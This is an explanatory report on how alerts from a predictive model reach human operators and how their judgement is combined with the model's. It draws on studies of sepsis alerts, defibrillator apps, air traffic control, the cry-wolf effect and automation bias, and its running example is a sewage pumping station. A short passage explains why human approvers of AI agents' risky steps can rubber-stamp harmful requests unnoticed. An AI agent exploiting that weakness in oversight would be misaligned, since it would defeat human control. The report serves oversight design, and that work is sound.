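Phone delivery can fail even after successful tests, as a small trial in a Florida intensive care unit showed. The trial, reported in *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* (Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues, 2016), compared three ways to tell clinicians that software had detected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software randomly selected a notice in the electronic health record, a pager message, or a notification on the clinician's own iPhone or iPad.

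The researchers aimed to send 240 alerts but stopped the trial after 48 alerts to 23 clinicians, because the phone route had delivered none. They had randomly assigned 22 of the 48 alerts to that route. Before sending each one, the software checked whether the hospital's app was running and connected. The check failed every time, so the software sent all 22 alerts by pager instead. All three alert routes had worked in a pilot. The researchers' best guess is that the app wasn't running, perhaps because busy clinicians had not opened it at the start of their shift.

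Clinicians acknowledged the pager alerts after a median of 102 minutes and the health-record notices after 169. There were so few alerts that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The trial therefore doesn't show which route is best, and it has no data on how quickly people respond to phone alerts.

It does show why a second route is useful, since clinicians eventually acknowledged all 48 alerts. But a backup that works well can hide a failure in the main route, so the software should report every time it uses the backup.

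### What the message should contain

The sepsis alerts gave only the words "Shock alert: sepsis detected" and a room number. That may be enough for a clinician who can walk to the bed. An operator at home at 02:00 needs more, for example:

> Pump 2 at Mill Lane station may be blocked and may stop at about 03:00. The chance of a real fault is 1 in 12. Pump speed has risen 20% in half an hour while flow stayed level, and no maintenance is booked. You can start the standby pump, view readings or pass this to a colleague. The standby pump will start automatically at 02:12 unless you decide otherwise.

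The location comes first because A may be responsible for several stations. IEC requires every device that gives an alarm to identify its source. She knows what to look for from the predicted event, and the probability helps her choose between this alert and another. The evidence lets her compare the readings with what she knows about recent work on the pump.

An alert should give the deadline as a clock time rather than "in 60 minutes", so that it is still correct if the notification arrives 20 minutes late. The alert's priority should also indicate how the recipient should adjust her other work. Under the medical standard, a high-priority alarm means interrupting that work, a medium-priority one means replanning it, and a low-priority one means taking the condition into account in later plans.

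NVKF advises that staff should be able to read an alarm on the phone without touching it. It also suggests that the screen show at least two current vital signs and let staff view the monitor's curves. For a pump, the equivalent would be flow and motor current, with a graph of the past few hours.

Not all of this fits in the notification. Apple limits a regular notification to 4 kilobytes, which is enough for text but not for a useful camera image. Firebase recommends putting the content in the message instead of having the app fetch it first, since a slow network could delay the display. But Apple's *Creating the Remote Notification Payload* warns developers never to include sensitive information, because delivery is not guaranteed. A sensible compromise is to show the station, event and deadline in the notification, and keep the detailed readings and the start button in the app, behind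 a login.

### Seen, accepted and resolved

The server should record separately when the operator saw an alert, when someone accepted it and when someone resolved the problem. A single "acknowledged" time can be badly misleading. In the sepsis trial, clinicians had to log in to the health record to acknowledge an alert, and many seem to have treated the patient first. Among patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments, about 40% of acknowledgements came after the treatment was complete. One alert went unacknowledged for 34 hours. Dziadzko and colleagues point out that the times they measured probably don't show when clinicians became aware of the alerts.

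The opposite mistake, treating "seen" as "accepted", is more dangerous. If A glances at the notification and falls asleep again, the app marks it as seen and the server does not try B. In the medical standard, "acknowledged" means only that an operator has silenced the current sound, and accepting responsibility is a separate function.

An alert can also end without anyone fixing anything. A change in flow may bring the model's estimate below the threshold while the blockage is still there. The record should therefore state whether the alert ended because the estimate fell, A found no fault, or she cleared a blockage. Engineers can later use these reasons as labels.

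Under the standard, neither operators nor their organisation may edit or delete entries in its alarm log. This protects both A and the utility if they later disagree about whether she received an alert.

### When the phone or the rota is wrong

If A's phone has no signal or a flat battery, the server will detect that receipts have stopped. The app can still warn A about a lost connection, but if the battery is flat, only the server can raise the alarm, by alerting B or the control room. NVKF suggests a second network, such as 4G alongside Wi-Fi, for hospitals that need more protection. An operator at home could have a landline or a second phone on a different network.

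An outdated rota is harder to detect because the equipment still works. The server alerts someone who is on holiday, that person's phone sends a receipt, and nobody answers. In the sepsis trial, clinicians had to claim their patients at the start of a shift, and 21 of 69 alerts concerned patients whom no participant had claimed. Those alerts followed the hospital's usual procedure. NVKF advises hospitals to raise an alarm if no device is assigned to a room. The pumping station can do the same if operators log in when they start work and the server warns a supervisor whenever nobody is logged in.

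An intruder with a stolen account could read the alerts, and could also accept every one and do nothing. Each false acceptance would stop the server from looking for someone who would respond. IEC requires that an organisation be able to restrict which controls people can use remotely, and that operators be unable to change those restrictions. For the pumping station, this could mean letting the app start the standby pump but requiring a second person's approval to shut down the station. The server should also tell B when A has accepted an alert, so that B might notice something odd.

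### Delivered in minutes, read after hours

Sending alerts to phones faster helps little if nobody is checking the messages. *Timely transmission of alert events and prompt management of ventricular arrhythmias* (Yanagisawa, Inden and colleagues, 2026) describes a 71-year-old man with an implanted defibrillator, a device that detects dangerous heart rhythms and can correct them with a shock. An app on his iPhone sent the device's alerts to the hospital, replacing a console that worked only near his bed.

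At 11:30 one morning, as he was leaving home, his heart went into a dangerously fast rhythm. The device shocked his heart about a minute later, and the app sent an alert at 11:35. Staff on holiday duty reviewed the alert about three hours later and had a doctor call him in. He reached the hospital within another hour and went home after further treatment.

The app sent 22 of 25 alerts (88%) within an hour of the event, compared with 8 of 14 (57%) for the console. The console had a shorter median delay, at 3.3 minutes against 12.6 for the app, but the app avoided the long delays that occurred when the patient was away from the console.

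For both the app and the console, staff took far longer to review alerts than the technology took to send them. Transmission took only minutes, but the median time from transmission to review was 13.1 hours for the app's alerts and 16 hours for the three console alerts with a record.

This is weak evidence about the app. All the alerts came from one patient, and the two systems mostly reported different kinds of events. The statistical test also treated his repeated alerts as independent. Two of the researchers belong to a department sponsored by Medtronic, which makes the app. The slow reviews are easier to believe because the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Yanagisawa and colleagues also say the delays match the one to two days found in earlier studies.

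The patient was safe during those three hours partly because the defibrillator had not waited for anyone. It acted first and reported afterwards.

### A time budget for silence

The pumping station can have a similar fallback. If nobody decides in time, the process should move to a safe state, where it can wait for a person without doing much harm. Here, that means running the standby pump. Switching everything off is not always safe, since a sewage station that stops pumping will eventually flood.

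To find the deadline, engineers can work backwards from 03:00, when the blocked pump would stop. Driving to the station takes 40 minutes, so someone must leave by 02:20 if the standby pump doesn't work. Starting it and checking the flow takes five minutes, so it has to start by 02:15 at the latest. Allowing each operator one minute for delivery and five minutes to answer gives this schedule:

| Time | What happens if nobody answers |
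|---|---|
| 02:00 | The server alerts operator A |
| 02:06 | The server alerts operator B |
| 02:12 | The standby pump starts automatically |
| 02:17 | If the flow has not recovered, the server calls everyone on the list |
| 02:20 | Last chance to leave for the station |
| 03:00 | The blocked pump stops |

The 02:12 deadline should apply to a decision about the pump, because A might accept the alert at 02:04 and then do nothing. If B picks up the phone only at 02:11, the app could postpone the deadline, but not beyond 02:15. If the standby pump fails, the server has three minutes to find a driver after two operators have failed to answer.

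The timer should run in the controller at the station. If it ran on the server, the same network failure could stop the alert from reaching A and the start command from reaching the pump.

A second operator also helps less when both operators can fail for the same reason. If A and B each fail to answer one alert in ten, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one alert in a hundred. But if half of A's failures come from network outages or rota mistakes that also affect B, both will fail on about 5% of alerts, or about 11 of the station's 218 a month.

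Given the model's 8% precision, only about one of those 11 alerts would concern a real fault, so the standby pump would start needlessly about ten times a month. The extra electricity and wear are minor compared with a flooded street. If the only safe state were a full shutdown, ten needless shutdowns a month would probably be unacceptable. The utility could then reserve the automatic response for predictions with a much higher risk, and pay someone to stay awake to handle the rest.

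## How do operators respond to alerts that are often wrong?

After repeated false alerts, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. At the pumping station, where there are about eleven false alerts for every true one, this effect could undo most of the model's benefit. In experiments, however, it almost disappears when people have an easy way to check whether an alert is true.

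### Compliance and reliance

Alerts also affect what the operator does between them. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance, acting when the machine sends an alert, from reliance, taking no precaution when it hasn't sent one. An operator who ignores the 02:00 alert is not complying, while one who checks the readings in the app every hour without an alert is not relying on the machine.

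In theory, operators' compliance with alerts should depend on precision, which is 8% at the station. Their reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is correct, which is about 99.98% of the time (9,780 of 9,782 silent checks). An operator could therefore doubt every alert and still reasonably pay no attention to the station when there is no alert.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep the two apart. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The others had a voice alert of one of three kinds:

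- a perfect one
- one prone to false alarms, which caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure
- one prone to misses, which never gave a false alarm but caught only 8 of the 40 failures

False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a true alarm, against 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid, probably because they looked at the gauge before pressing the key. Misses did not slow responses to alarms, which averaged 0.37 seconds. The group with false alarms was also worse at telling failures from normal readings than the group with no aid, even though its aid caught every failure.

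False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory doesn't predict. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could have given the joystick their full attention until the voice sounded. But in the seconds before any alert or failure, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 98 for the group with a perfect aid and 131 for the group with no aid. Apparently they kept glancing at the gauge. The miss-prone aid also harmed tracking, with an average error of 182. Each group had only about eight students, so the difference between the two faulty aids could be due to chance.

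False alarms might make people trust an alarm system less even when it is silent, because false alarms are obvious, whereas misses may go unnoticed. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler removed that difference in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* by telling participants whether each answer was correct. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, and before most images a red or green signal suggested whether the digit was there. In two groups, green signals were right 90% of the time. Students used them in the group whose red signals were right 95% of the time, but the green signals had no measurable effect on answers in the group whose red signals were right only 75% of the time. Changing the reliability of the green signals didn't affect compliance with the red ones.

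So visibility alone can't explain the result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, and so take precautions at any sign that the system is unreliable. If so, an engineer who lowers the station's threshold to catch one more fault may also lead the operator to start checking the readings between alerts, a job the model was supposed to take over.

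### Answering some alerts and ignoring others

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

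Matching is a poor strategy when the operator can't tell one alert from another. If she answers a random 8% of the station's 218 monthly alerts, she will make about 17 checks and catch about 1.5 of the 18 faults the model flagged. Suppose again that a miss is as bad as 100 needless checks. Matching is then as bad as about 1,670 needless checks a month, which is far worse than answering every alert (200) and almost as bad as ignoring them all or switching the model off (1,800).

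The result is better if all 18 hits are messages about one slow blockage, since the operator then only has to answer one of them. She has a 78% chance of doing so, but only about a 50% chance of answering one in the first 40 minutes, while there is still time to drive out and save the pump.

Average response rates can suggest matching even when many people are using a different strategy. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students inspect containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. A red light marked the containers that an alarm system classified as faulty. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the red lights were correct. The students knew these figures from a practice round and a table, but could not check individual alarms.

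By the second half of the experiment, students in the 10% group responded to about 16% of alarms on average, which looks like matching, but the average hides large differences between individuals. Of the 35 students in the three groups with precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some of them, and 3 answered practically all. Similarly, a 16% response rate in a utility's records could mean that every operator answers one alert in six, or that one operator in six answers every alert and the others ignore them.

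Ignoring the alarms was sensible for students in the 10% and 30% groups. They earned two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so both kinds of error carried the same penalty, and the cost rule gives a threshold of 50%. Manzey and colleagues point out that the cry-wolf effect can be rational in such a case, though not safe. Errors at the pumping station have very different consequences, but the operator doesn't bear them in the same proportion as the utility does. She loses sleep if she responds to a false alarm, but if she ignores a real one, the flood is in someone else's street. Her threshold for getting up may therefore be far higher than the one engineers calculated, even if she understands the model perfectly well.

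### When operators can check

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check the alarm by opening a heat image of the container, which showed with certainty whether the alarm was right. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the students could not do the arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the groups with 10% and 30% precision, nobody ignored more than nine alarms in ten, and only two of the 32 students ignored more than half. The students kept checking almost every alarm, although most checks found nothing. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to stop checking once they knew that nine alarms in ten were false. Students in the 90% group often didn't check, although this carried the same 10% risk of error as not checking in the 10% group. The points were still symmetrical, so the students seem to have disliked misses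 for reasons of their own.

Checking reduced the number of arithmetic tasks students completed by about 19% in the three groups with precision of 50% or less, compared with their counterparts in the first experiment.

In a third experiment, Manzey and colleagues added a second measurement, which lengthened each check from about 8 seconds to 14. Checking remained the most common response in every group except the one with 90% precision. In the fourth experiment, they added another task, and the extra workload changed how people responded. They also cite Bliss and Dunn, who found that a heavier workload can greatly strengthen the cry-wolf effect.

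These results are a good reason to put a graph, a camera image and the maintenance log one tap away from the alert. They may not fully apply to the pumping station, where a check takes 20 minutes rather than 14 seconds and rarely gives certainty. An operator with one station could probably keep checking everything, but one with nine stations and a three-hour backlog would be under far more pressure than these students.

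### Air traffic controllers

Controllers who guide aircraft between airports have software that warns them when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 of these alerts. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. If false alerts caused a cry-wolf effect, controllers at the centres with the highest shares of false alerts would be expected to ignore more true alerts or respond to them later.

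Air traffic control centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true. A conference version of their analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close to each other.

The most likely explanation is that controllers can see the aircraft for themselves. They often changed a flight's course before the alert sounded, so they were already solving the problem it flagged. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* describes the same pattern. Controllers did not respond to most alerts, and when they did act, they had usually done so before the alert. Their radar display serves the same purpose as the heat image in Manzey's second experiment. This explanation also fits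 Wickens and colleagues' finding that compliance was lower where the conflict was hard to visualise.

The operator of an unattended pumping station, by contrast, isn't watching the readings when an alert arrives. Her alerts are also much less precise, at 8% against 55%. A comparison of five facilities can't rule out a modest effect, because the facilities presumably differ in traffic and staffing too.

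Even true alerts can be useless. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used how long alerts lasted, and whether and when controllers responded, to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route between airports and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low were a nuisance. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. The reassuring findings of Wickens and colleagues may not apply to a system with so many false alerts.

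### Automation bias

Operators can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, and follow the machine when other available evidence contradicts it. In *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe operators' "apparent over-reliance on automation" as a recognised source of bad outcomes.

The joystick experiment shows that the same people can make both mistakes. Students whose aid often gave false alarms responded slowly to true alarms, but they also pressed the key for 35% of the false ones while the gauge in front of them was within its safe range. The gauge was hard to read, which explains some of these errors, but it can't explain all of the harm because students who had only the gauge did better.

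Manzey's second experiment is a milder example. Students in the 10% group made the right decision on 98% of alarms because they checked nearly all of them. In the 90% group, many students followed alarms without checking, and only 87% of decisions were right. The students with the better alarm system made worse decisions about its alarms, although accepting a few errors to save time may have been reasonable.

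Warning students about the aid's errors did not prevent the problem. Dixon and colleagues told their students beforehand that the aid was "not perfectly reliable" and which kind of error to expect, and Manzey's students saw the exact error rates. Neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so a warning may still help somewhat.

Automation bias is hard to see in ordinary records, because agreement with a machine that is usually right looks the same whether or not the person thought about it. This also applies to people who approve the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and may ask permission before a risky step. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are harmful and a reviewer approves 95. Her approval rate is the same whether she rejected exactly the harmful ones or rejected five at random, in which case she would stop, on average, only one of the 20 harmful requests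 in every 400. To tell the difference, somebody has to know which requests were harmful and count how many she approved.

### Priorities, procedures and AI recommendations in Torino

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), from the Politecnico di Torino and partner institutions, had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an ordinary alarm list and a second had prioritised alarms. A third had prioritised alarms and also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper. A fourth had all of this plus AI recommendations.

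Prioritised alarms made little difference during the two simpler faults. The third fault caused an alarm flood, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. During this fault, the group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors (p = 0.034) and had longer response times (p = 0.002). Amazu and colleagues define response time for this fault as how long the participant kept the reactor under control, so longer is better, although they treat the longer times as a drawback.

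The comparison between these two groups involved 31 statistical tests, of which one or two would probably look significant by chance. Seven were significant, so the priorities probably had some effect, but with so many tests, a p-value of 0.034 is only weak evidence that they changed the error rate.

With procedures on screen, participants responded faster to the simplest fault (p = 0.029) and acknowledged fewer alarms during the flood (p = 0.005). It is unclear whether fewer acknowledgements are good. Amazu and colleagues interpret frequent acknowledgement as better alarm management in one place and as a sign of missing the critical alarm in another, so acknowledging an alarm evidently doesn't show much about what the operator has understood.

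Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared people with and without AI recommendations in a related experiment with 47 participants. Their software identified the fault and recommended a procedure with specific settings. They report lower perceived workload and better awareness of the situation among people who had this help. This is encouraging for operators facing an alarm flood, but it doesn't rule out automation bias, because someone who accepts every recommendation without thinking would also find the work easier.

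### Graded alerts

An ordinary alert is either on or off, so the operator is left to treat all 218 alike. Wiczorek and Manzey explain in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that ignoring alarms endangers safety, but checking all of them means getting less other work done. Graded alerts, which researchers call likelihood alarms, are meant to avoid both problems.

Suppose the station's software labelled 30 of its 218 alerts "likely" and the rest "possible", and that 14 of the 18 true alerts were among the 30. An operator with time for only 30 checks would catch 14 faults by following the labels, compared with two or three by choosing at random. The four faults labelled "possible" would be more likely to go unchecked than before, since she would have a good reason to leave them for later.

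Experiments on graded alerts have given mixed results. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) reports earlier research showing that three-stage alarms can reduce the problems of ordinary alarms and improve people's decisions. But Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that pilots did no better with three alert levels than with two. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, also found no advantage over ordinary alarms when checking took more effort. This is surprising, because sorting alerts should save the most effort when each check is demanding. A utility that wants graded alerts should therefore test them with its own operators first.

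### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

The article also names automation bias, and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Judging by the students who followed false alarms after a clear warning, awareness is not enough. The requirement to interpret the output correctly may help more, if providers meet it by showing the pump's speed and flow next to the alert.

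A delay that became law in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model that protects a drinking-water pump could therefore fall under Article 14, but the list doesn't mention sewage.

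## How should the machine's output and the operator's judgement be combined?

The utility needs to decide in advance what to do when the model predicts a blockage but the operator, after looking at the readings, thinks the pump is fine. It could act when either reports a fault, or only when both do. It could let the operator decide after seeing the alert, or weight the two judgements. It could also let the model decide some cases alone and pass the rest to the operator, which researchers call deferral.

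To compare these rules, suppose the operator recognises 80% of faults from the readings and wrongly sees a fault in 10% of fault-free intervals. The model still has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

### Either or both

If an alarm from either the model or the operator is enough, the station misses only the faults that both overlook. That is 10% of 20%, or 2%, so sensitivity rises to 98%. But a false alarm from either one also counts, so the false-positive rate rises to 11.8%. If both have to agree, sensitivity falls to 72% (90% of 80%) and the false-positive rate to 0.2% (2% of 10%). Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive the same formulas for pairs of medical tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. The formulas assume independent errors, meaning that the operator is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong.

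| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Faulty intervals caught, of 20 | False reports a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 2% | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Operator alone | 80% | 10% | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |
| Either | 98% | 11.8% | 19.6 | 1,178 | 1.6% |
| Both | 72% | 0.2% | 14.4 | 20 | 42% |

The "both" rule also takes much less work than the "either" rule, because the operator only has to check intervals that raise an alert. She checks 218 intervals a month, and the result is the same as if she had checked all 10,000. Under the "either" rule, she would have to check the 9,782 intervals without an alert, which is the monitoring the model was supposed to take over. A utility can still use a weaker version of the "either" rule, in which she acts on faults she happens to hear about.

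The best rule depends on how bad a needless action is. Suppose again that a miss is as bad as 100 needless checks and a needless drive as bad as 20, and count each faulty interval as a separate fault. Driving out after every alert would do as much harm each month as 4,200 needless checks, mostly through needless trips. Driving out only when the operator agrees would reduce that to 960, plus the 218 checks. If needlessly starting the standby pump is only as bad as one needless check, the total is 400 for acting on every alert and 580 for waiting for agreement. So the station should start the pump after any alert but send someone only after the operator confirms it.

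### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much each opinion should change the estimated risk. Write $F$ for a fault, $N$ for no fault, $A$ for an alert and $C$ for the operator's confirmation. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid A,C)}{P(N\mid A,C)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(A\mid N)}\times\frac{P(C\mid F,A)}{P(C\mid N,A)}$$

The first factor is the prior odds of a fault, 1 to 499. The second is the model's likelihood ratio of 45. The third is the rate at which the operator confirms true alerts divided by the rate at which she confirms false ones. If her errors are independent of the model's, the alert doesn't change these rates, so the ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. When she denies a fault, the ratio is 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22.

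A confirmation therefore raises the odds from 45:499 to 360:499, and the risk from about 8% to 42%. A denial lowers the odds to 10:499, and the risk to about 2%.

A 2% chance of a fault is still twice the 1% threshold at which a check is worthwhile, so an alert should be rechecked even after the operator denies it. The operator misses one fault in five, and a missed fault has serious consequences. Looking at the same graph again would add little, so the recheck should use something new, such as a camera image or the next few readings.

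The same multiplication works when the model is silent, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 for the silence:

| Model | Operator | Risk of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Sees a fault | 42% |
| Alert | Sees no fault | 2% |
| Silence | Sees a fault | 0.16% |
| Silence | Sees no fault | 0.005% |

The simple rules are special cases of this table. An action worth taking only when the risk is above 17%, like the drive, requires both the alert and the operator's agreement. An action worth taking above 1% requires only the alert. The "either" rule makes sense only for an action worth taking at a risk of 0.1%. An operator who suspects a problem when the model has raised no alert therefore needs much better evidence than an ordinary look at the readings. To raise the risk to 1%, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 49, which a report of sewage in the street probably has.

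Engineers can do better by using the model's calibrated risk instead of treating all alerts alike. That risk already includes the base rate, so they only need to convert it to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio for the operator's answer. If the model gives 3% and the operator confirms the alert, the risk rises to about 20%. If the model gives 30% and the operator denies it, the risk falls to about 9%. A high predicted risk can therefore still warrant a response after a denial, whereas the "both" rule always dismisses an alert that the operator denies.

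### Shared errors

Combining the operator's judgement with the model's output helps much less if both make the same mistakes. They probably will, because they often rely on the same readings. A badly mounted pressure sensor, for example, can cause errors in both.

Suppose the operator confirms 40% of the model's false alerts instead of 10%. Her likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 2. She now confirms about 14 true alerts and 80 false ones, so a confirmation raises the risk only to about 15%. That is below the 17% needed to justify the drive, so her confirmation would no longer be enough to send anyone. A denial is also weaker evidence, leaving a risk of about 3%.

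An ordinary test of the operator could miss this. If she wrongly sees a fault in 9% of the silent intervals, her overall false-positive rate is still 10%, because so few fault-free intervals have alerts. The correlation between her false alarms and the model's would be only 0.14, but it would quadruple the number of false alerts that get past her. Engineers need to measure separately how often she confirms false alerts.

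When errors are dependent, the combined rates need a correction. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, adds the covariance of the two tests' errors to the product of their rates. At the station, the covariance is 0.6 percentage points, which raises the false-positive rate of the "both" rule from 0.2% to 0.8%.

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that when the model and the operator raise the same false alarms, the "both" rule performs worse. The "either" rule performs slightly better, because two false alarms in the same interval count only once. Shared misses hurt the "either" rule and help the "both" rule. For example, if the operator catches only 50% of the faults that the model misses, instead of 80%, the sensitivity of the "either" rule falls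 from 98% to 95%.

*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two limits on the damage that hold however the errors are related. The false-positive rate of the "either" rule cannot exceed the sum of the two separate rates, here 12%. The sensitivity of the "both" rule cannot fall below the sum of the two sensitivities minus one, here 70%. Neither limit protects against the problem above, in which the operator accepts false alerts with little scrutiny.

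### Asking before showing the alert

In most systems the operator sees the alert first and then decides. If she reviews only alerts, the station's sensitivity can't exceed 90% and its false-positive rate can't exceed 2%. The station's actual rates within those limits are hard to predict from separate tests of the machine and the operator, because the alert influences her judgement.

*Deep-learning tool for early identification of non-traumatic intracranial hemorrhage etiology* reports that clinicians' average accuracy in judging the cause of brain bleeds on scans rose from 73% to 80% when they could see the model's probabilities. But their average sensitivity for one kind of blood-vessel malformation fell from 66% to 46%, although the uncertainty was wide. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which describes a liver-scan system, warns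 that AI results can bias radiologists unconsciously and that senior radiologists may put their own judgement first.

The app could reduce the alert's influence by showing the operator the pump's readings first and revealing the model's estimate only after she has recorded her view. Her answer would then be closer to a second opinion, though not fully independent, because a faulty sensor would still mislead her. A phone call to someone at the station helps with that problem.

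The blind look takes time. In the 02:00 example, the standby pump starts at 02:12 unless someone decides otherwise, so there is time for a one-minute first impression but not for a full 20-minute check. For a burst pipe, even a minute may be too long. Without the model's guidance about where to look, the operator could also miss a pattern that the alert would have shown.

Being woken at 02:00 also tells the operator that the model has flagged something. The utility could disguise this by sending her ordinary intervals to judge as well, but if these made up half the requests, she would have 14 a day instead of 7, and nearly five hours of checking instead of 2.4. It is probably better to use the blind look only on a random sample of less urgent alerts. If she confirms 10% of false alerts blind and 40% after seeing the estimate, engineers know roughly how much of her agreement comes from the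 alert itself.

When the operator has seen the machine's estimate, the software also has to avoid counting the alert twice. Suppose she reads "1 in 12", finds some supporting evidence and reports a 40% chance of a fault. Her 40% already includes the alert, so multiplying the odds by 45 again would raise it to about 97%. The software should either accept her figure as the final estimate or ask her only what she found.

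### Setting the weight from the operator's record

So far the operator's 80% and 10% have been assumptions, but a utility can estimate them from her past answers. It can use a confusion matrix, a table that compares her answers with what was later found to be true. The table counts how many true alerts she confirmed and denied, and how many false ones. Dividing the share of true alerts she confirmed by the share of false alerts she confirmed gives her likelihood ratio. An operator who confirms 60% of true alerts and 30% of false ones has a ratio of 2, so her confirmation should count for much less than that of a colleague with a ratio of 8.

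The third factor in the formula above is about alerts, so a table built only from alerts measures exactly what is needed and already includes the errors the operator shares with the model. It provides little evidence of how well she would do in intervals without an alert.

The main difficulty is the small number of faults. If an operator has confirmed eight of ten true alerts, her real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Short records can also produce absurd weights. If an operator has confirmed all 5 true alerts and denied all 20 false ones, the software would calculate a 100% risk of a fault after her next confirmation. Adding one imaginary case to each of the four counts (true alerts confirmed or denied, and false alerts confirmed or denied) gives a more sensible likelihood ratio of about 19, and a risk after confirmation of 63%. With several operators, engineers can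 start each newcomer's estimate at the group's average and move it towards her own record as that grows.

When nobody knows which answers were right, a method published in 1979 by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene can still estimate error rates, provided that several people have judged the same cases. It first treats the majority answer as true. It then calculates each person's confusion matrix against those provisional answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the people who seem accurate, and repeats these two steps until little changes. The basic version assumes that people err independently. If five of six operators misread a sensor in the same way, the method will treat their answer as correct and rate the sixth as less accurate.

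*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) applies this kind of weighting to a person who gives only a label and a model that gives probabilities. Its tests on noisy photographs show that the combined probabilities can be wrong even after the model has been calibrated. On the noisiest images, with 5,000 calibration examples, the model's confidence was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points and the combination's by 8.0. Recalibrating the combination cut its error to 3.4 points. A utility comparing a combined risk with a 1% threshold should therefore check the calibration of the combined risk as well as the model's.

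### Learning to defer

Asking the operator about every alert is wasteful if the model is nearly certain of some of them. In rejection learning, the older approach, the model hands a case to a person whenever its confidence is too low, regardless of whether that person would do better.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which takes the person's accuracy into account. Their example is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide even though it is uncertain. They also proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's expected loss is the same in every case, so learning to defer improves on rejection learning only when the person is better at some cases than others.

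Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule when all errors are equally bad. For readings $x$, true state $Y$ and operator's answer $M$, the model should defer when

$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\;P(M=Y\mid x)$$

The decision should go to whichever is more likely to be right, the model or the operator. If the model's best guess has a 70% chance of being right and the operator gets 80% of similar cases right, the operator should decide.

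At a pumping station, errors are not equally bad and asking takes time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferral as a charge for the expert's errors plus a fixed charge for asking. With a check costing 1, a needless drive 20 and a missed fault 100, the expected costs at a predicted risk $p$ are:

- $100p$ if the software does nothing
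- $20(1-p)$ if it sends a technician without asking
- $1 + 20p + 2(1-p)$ if it asks the operator, who misses 20% of faults and sends 10% of needless trips

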